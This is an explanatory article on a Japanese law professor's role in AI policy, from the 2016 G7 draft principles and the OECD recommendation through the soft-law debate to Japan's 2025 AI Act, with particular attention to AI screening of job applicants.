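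He illustrates the legal danger with a case from Houston. By his account, the city's school district dismissed the teachers a vendor's algorithm had rated lowest, but could not explain the ratings because the vendor kept its source code secret. The teachers sued, and he says the court ruled that the district could no longer use the algorithm.

The 2017 decision did not go that far. A federal judge let the teachers go to trial on their claim that secret scores denied them a fair procedure, but he rejected their other constitutional claims. He also wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with fair procedure, the right remedy is to overturn the policy of using it. The two sides then settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The practical result was close to what Hirano describes, but it came from the settlement. The case would also do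 little for his students, because the American constitution's guarantee of fair procedure binds public bodies, and most companies that reject graduates are private.

In 2026, Hirano said that AI suits "mechanical decisions", such as sorting cucumbers by shape or calling a tennis ball in or out, but that people should be cautious about using it for "value judgments" such as hiring and promotion. He gave the example of the baseball player Shohei Ohtani, whose effect on his teammates statistics do not fully measure. He also thinks start-ups should meet the same standard as large firms, an idea he takes from product liability, under which a family restaurant is liable for food poisoning just as a big food company is.

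His second test is whether the decision affects someone's life or rights. The two tests can conflict. For example, deciding whether a pedestrian is in the road is about as mechanical as a line call, but a wrong answer can kill. Hirano has never argued that cars should leave that decision to people. His 2018 slides cite an American finding that human choice or error plays a part in 94 per cent of crashes.

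## What did he do on government expert bodies, and what came of it?

Most of Hirano's government work has been for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which oversees telecommunications. Chuo University lists studies he wrote for the ministry's research institute on terms that people accept with a click (2010) and on fees for ending a mobile contract early (2014). He has also sat on the ministry's telecommunications and consumer panels for years, and has chaired a committee on consumer protection since October 2025.

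Hirano began serving on government expert bodies on AI in 2016. Details of the roles below come from his slides and his university, except for the last role, which official records confirm.

| Body | Convened by | Dates of the body | Hirano's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on AI networking | MIC | January to June 2016 | Vice-chair |
| Conference toward AI Network Society | MIC | From October 2016 | Vice-chair |
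| Committee on AI R&D Principles | MIC | 2016 to 2017 | Chair |
| Council on human-centric AI principles | Cabinet Office | April 2018 to March 2019 | Member |
| AI expert group (AIGO) | OECD | September 2018 to February 2019 | Member and co-representative of Japan |
| AI governance study group | MIC | From 2018 | Chair |
| AI System Study Group | Cabinet Office | 2024 to 2025 | Member |

### Eight principles for the G7

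In April 2016 Japan hosted the G7's communications ministers in Takamatsu. Sanae Takaichi, then the MIC minister and later prime minister, proposed that the G7 countries lead an international discussion of principles for AI development, with help from the OECD. As a starting point, she handed out eight draft principles that the conference Hirano vice-chaired had prepared. According to Hirano's *AI法案とAI制度研究会* (2025), a set of slides on Japan's AI bill, they covered transparency, help for users, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability.

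The other ministers agreed to hold the discussion but did not adopt the list. Chuo University's *Prof. Hirano gives speech at Carnegie Endowment in D.C* (2017) reports that the panels' results "gained approval" at the meeting, which obscures this difference.

The committee that Hirano chaired then turned the list into draft guidelines for AI developers, which MIC published in July 2017. The guidelines were not legally binding. They added a ninth principle, that systems from different makers should be able to work together. Under the draft, a company building a delivery robot for hospitals, for example, would be expected to test it in a closed space before release, make its decisions possible to check and explain as far as the technology allowed, and give people a way to shut it down or disconnect it from the network. The company would also be expected to protect privacy, guard against prejudice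 in the training data and keep users informed.

Some developers still thought the draft went too far. After what Hirano remembered as a keen debate, the draft covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of tasks a person can. Hiroshi Maruyama and Yusuke Doi of Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, sent an opinion to the Cabinet Office's council in 2018, and Keidanren, the big-business federation, published its own AI strategy in 2019. In *AI's ELSI* (2021), Hirano cited both for the view that AGI was only a hypothesis and that neither guidelines nor law should cover it.

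He then argued the opposite in his slides. Drawing on the American judge Richard Posner, he wrote that scientists put the advance of knowledge first while policymakers put public safety first, so they will sometimes disagree about which dangers matter. He also defended science fiction, which the objectors wanted to keep out of the discussion, as the kind of hypothetical case that American law schools use in teaching, and wrote, with four exclamation marks, that looking down on it was nonsense. The developers had a fair practical point, since a machine can't be tested before anyone can describe it, but that is a reason to keep the guidance general, and this guidance was general as well as voluntary.

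### Did Japan shape the OECD principles?

Hirano has often claimed that this work influenced the AI principles that governments adopted in 2019. In a 2020 article, he wrote that the MIC and Cabinet Office principles had contributed to the OECD's recommendation of May 2019 and to the G20's principles the following month. His slides show a chain from Japan to the G7 and the OECD, and then to the G20.

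The last link is well supported. G20 ministers met in Japan in June 2019 and stated that their principles were "drawn from" the OECD's, a phrase Hirano highlights in his slides.

The link between Japan's proposals and the OECD's recommendation is harder to establish. Japan raised AI policy early and held a conference on it jointly with the OECD, and Hirano presented the Japanese proposals in Paris. He then joined AIGO, the OECD expert group that did preparatory work for the recommendation at meetings in Paris, at MIT and elsewhere. But the group had more than 50 experts, from governments, companies, trade unions and universities.

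The overlap between the Japanese and OECD texts doesn't settle the matter. Transparency, security, safety and accountability appear in the headings of both lists, and the OECD text also mentions privacy and human dignity, but by 2019 several other lists of AI principles covered the same topics. Controllability, the Japanese principle closest to Hirano's own work, has no heading in the OECD text, and OECD members added explicit wording about overriding a misbehaving system only in 2024. The OECD's principle 1.3 supports people who want to challenge an AI system's decision about them, which none of the eight Japanese headings mentions. Japan seems to have contributed, but Hirano's stronger claim that it led would need evidence from the drafting itself.

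### The case for soft law

All of these documents are soft law, meaning principles and guidelines that ask for compliance but, unlike binding legislation (hard law), carry no legal penalties. Hirano places Japan's soft-law approach between those of the European Union and the United States. The EU follows the precautionary principle and regulates before harm occurs, while the United States prefers "permissionless innovation", which lets companies go ahead and uses the law to deal with harm afterwards.

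In his 2022 slides he argued that new technology keeps changing, so a law written for today's systems may no longer fit once they are obsolete, and in the meantime it may deter inventions that would have saved many lives. He therefore thought flexible soft law might be more suitable for the AI of the time, though he conceded that it lacks enforcement. He also warned, following the American law professor Cass Sunstein, that frightened people ignore how unlikely a harm is and forget the benefits they are giving up. His example was countries that refused food from Fukushima even when it was not radioactive.

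Suppose a diagnostic AI would prevent 300 deaths a year and cause 20 through its errors (the numbers are invented). A licensing law delays its release by two years and halves the errors. The delay results in (300 − 20) × 2 = 560 more deaths, and the law then prevents 10 a year, so it takes 56 years to prevent as many deaths as the delay caused. But if the errors would really kill 280 people a year, the delay results in only 40 more deaths and the law prevents 140 a year, which makes up for the delay in under four months. Before release, perhaps nobody knows which number is right. Sunstein's warning is most useful when the probabilities are known, as with tested fish, and much less useful for a new kind of AI.

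Hirano's worry that laws will become outdated has some support. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's interim report of February 2025, strong models no longer depend on size. Legislators can revise laws, however, and one member of the group behind the report pointed out that Japan changes its copyright and privacy laws almost every year.

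The lack of enforcement has also been a problem in practice. Another member had explained Japan's AI guidelines to foreign companies and found that they lost interest once they heard there was no penalty.

In a December 2024 memorandum, Hirano pointed out that courts in product liability cases can use a guideline to judge whether a company was negligent or its product defective. If the hospital robot injures a nurse and its maker had ignored official advice to fit an emergency stop, her lawyer will cite that advice in court. A voluntary guideline can therefore cost a company money after an accident, but only if the victim sues and can prove the rest of the case.

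### Fourteen members and a prime minister

In July 2024 the government set up the AI System Study Group to consider whether Japan needed an AI law. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. The official list of 14 members also includes the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, a consumer adviser, practising lawyers and people from Fujitsu, NTT and Keidanren.

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida attended the first meeting on 2 August and set four principles: balance innovation against risk, stay flexible, fit in with international rules, and have the government buy and use AI properly. Hirano submitted a single slide, a translation of the OECD's principle 1.3.

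The official summary, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), gives the members' remarks without their names, so any attribution to Hirano is an inference. One speaker, very probably Hirano, worried about AI that screens students for jobs and asked whether its users were obeying existing law. After the ministers left, someone with the same concerns added that checks after the fact matter as much as certification beforehand. Another member warned that the opacity of AI makes some kinds of explanation technically infeasible.

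In September the group heard from companies, most of which wanted to rely on existing law and soft law. Preferred Networks, for example, argued that legislators should step in only where the market fails to weed out unethical AI. At the fourth meeting a member asked Google whether Japan should copy the American agency that had promised to enforce employment law against AI. Google's Eunice Huang replied that existing laws could handle AI's new risks and that new rules should only fill gaps. More surprisingly, Microsoft proposed stricter rules than Japan eventually adopted. Developers of very risky models would have to notify the government, and the computing infrastructure would be licensed to make sure they did.

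Many people supported using existing laws first, but for different reasons. Companies mainly wanted to avoid new duties. The member who sounds like Hirano wanted ministries to use the powers they had, and at the third meeting called for clear instructions to them to apply current law to AI, like those a US presidential order had given American agencies.

### The memorandum of 26 December

Hirano gave his views most fully in a 14-page memorandum he submitted to the fifth meeting, on 26 December 2024. He asked the government to check whether AI hiring complied with the ban on indirect discrimination in Japan's equal employment law. He criticized audits paid for by the software's seller, which he said can give "false assurance", and wanted independent auditors to publish their findings. He also thought applicants might need a right to opt out of AI screening, but doubted that students looking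 for work would dare to use it.

He also returned to AGI, writing that people had once dismissed its dangers as science fiction. He now recommended that the government at least track progress in AI regularly, and suggested that the country might one day need controls like those on nuclear material. This differs greatly from the 2022 slides, which warned against fear, but it fits his earlier defence of including AGI in the guidelines. The group's interim report lists loss of control over AGI among AI's possible risks, and it is the only risk in the table for which the report names no relevant law.

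The memorandum also shows where he thought the policy of relying on existing laws first might fail. He wrote that current law "may not be enough" on five points: plain explanations of decisions that shape a person's life, disclosure that overrides trade secrets, independent audits, review by outside researchers and the right to opt out.

Later that morning the group met again with Kishida's successor, Shigeru Ishiba. The minutes include a speech by an unnamed speaker. It was almost certainly Hirano, who had helped to write Japan's soft law, because the speech closely follows his memorandum. The speaker asked the Cabinet Office to lead a check on the use of AI across government, because some ministries were keen and others were not. He then told the prime minister that Japan had led the way to the OECD principles, but that few Japanese companies seemed to know them, and that employers were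 not giving rejected applicants the explanation and right of appeal in principle 1.3.

The members approved the draft report, and Ishiba told his ministers to prepare a bill quickly. After a public consultation, the final version came out on 4 February 2025. It cites a survey in which 77 per cent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and only 13 per cent thought existing rules made it safe to use. Even so, the report recommends binding rules only where voluntary efforts will not work.

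Hirano's influence is easiest to see in one sentence, which mentions concern about inappropriate AI screening of job applicants and asks the government to find out what is happening. The sentence was already in the 26 December draft, so it cannot have come from the memorandum, but may well have come from the August remarks. The report does not recommend his opt-out or his compulsory explanations for private employers.

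### A law without penalties

Parliament passed Japan's AI Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. According to a Cabinet Office summary, the prime minister heads an AI Strategy Headquarters that includes every cabinet minister. The government must draw up a basic plan for AI, issue guidelines that follow international norms, and investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. Businesses must cooperate with government measures.

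If a hiring program marks down women who took time off to have children, the government studies the case under article 16 of Japan's AI Act and gives the employer or the software company guidance and advice. Under article 7 the company "must" cooperate, but the government told parliament that this only means making its best efforts. If the company refuses, the Act provides no fine or order, and the labour ministry would have to show a breach of the equal employment law.

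In his interview with Science Portal, published in August 2026, Hirano called the Act a "semi-hard law", between binding legislation and guidelines. The label makes most sense in terms of whom the Act binds, since it requires the government to plan, issue guidelines and investigate, but places little more obligation on companies than a guideline would.

He argued for this design because strict rules might discourage research and use, and because lawmakers need facts to justify a restriction, while many of AI's risks have not yet materialized. In his view, officials should therefore enforce existing laws first. If those laws do not cover a harm, the failure shows what a new rule must do, and parliament can then add binding rules, perhaps in the laws for particular industries.

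According to Hirano, critics in parliament objected that best efforts and a duty to cooperate were too weak. He replied that it is hard to define the conditions for punishment before a problem has arisen. His answer is reasonable for AGI but weaker for AI hiring, whose problems he says are already clear in the United States.

His plan also depends on officials noticing the harm. An applicant unfairly rejected by a program gets the same short e-mail as other rejected applicants, so she has no reason to complain, and without complaints the labour ministry may see no gap in the law. The audits and compulsory explanations in Hirano's memorandum would help expose such cases, but Japan's AI Act does not require them. Investigators can ask a company for its data, but it can decline without penalty.

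Hirano's precedent for a gradual approach is the equal employment law, which came into force in 1986 without binding rules against discrimination in hiring and gained them in 1999. It shows that Japan sometimes turns soft law into hard law, but that this can take more than a decade. Instructions to enforce existing law have a different weakness, because a new government can withdraw them. President Trump revoked the American order 25 days after Hirano held it up as a model in his memorandum.

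There is still little evidence of how Japan's AI Act works in practice. The cabinet adopted the first basic plan in December 2025. In the 2026 interview, Hirano said the headquarters "may" help ministries enforce their own laws and watch for AI that could surpass people, but he gave no example of a case it had investigated.
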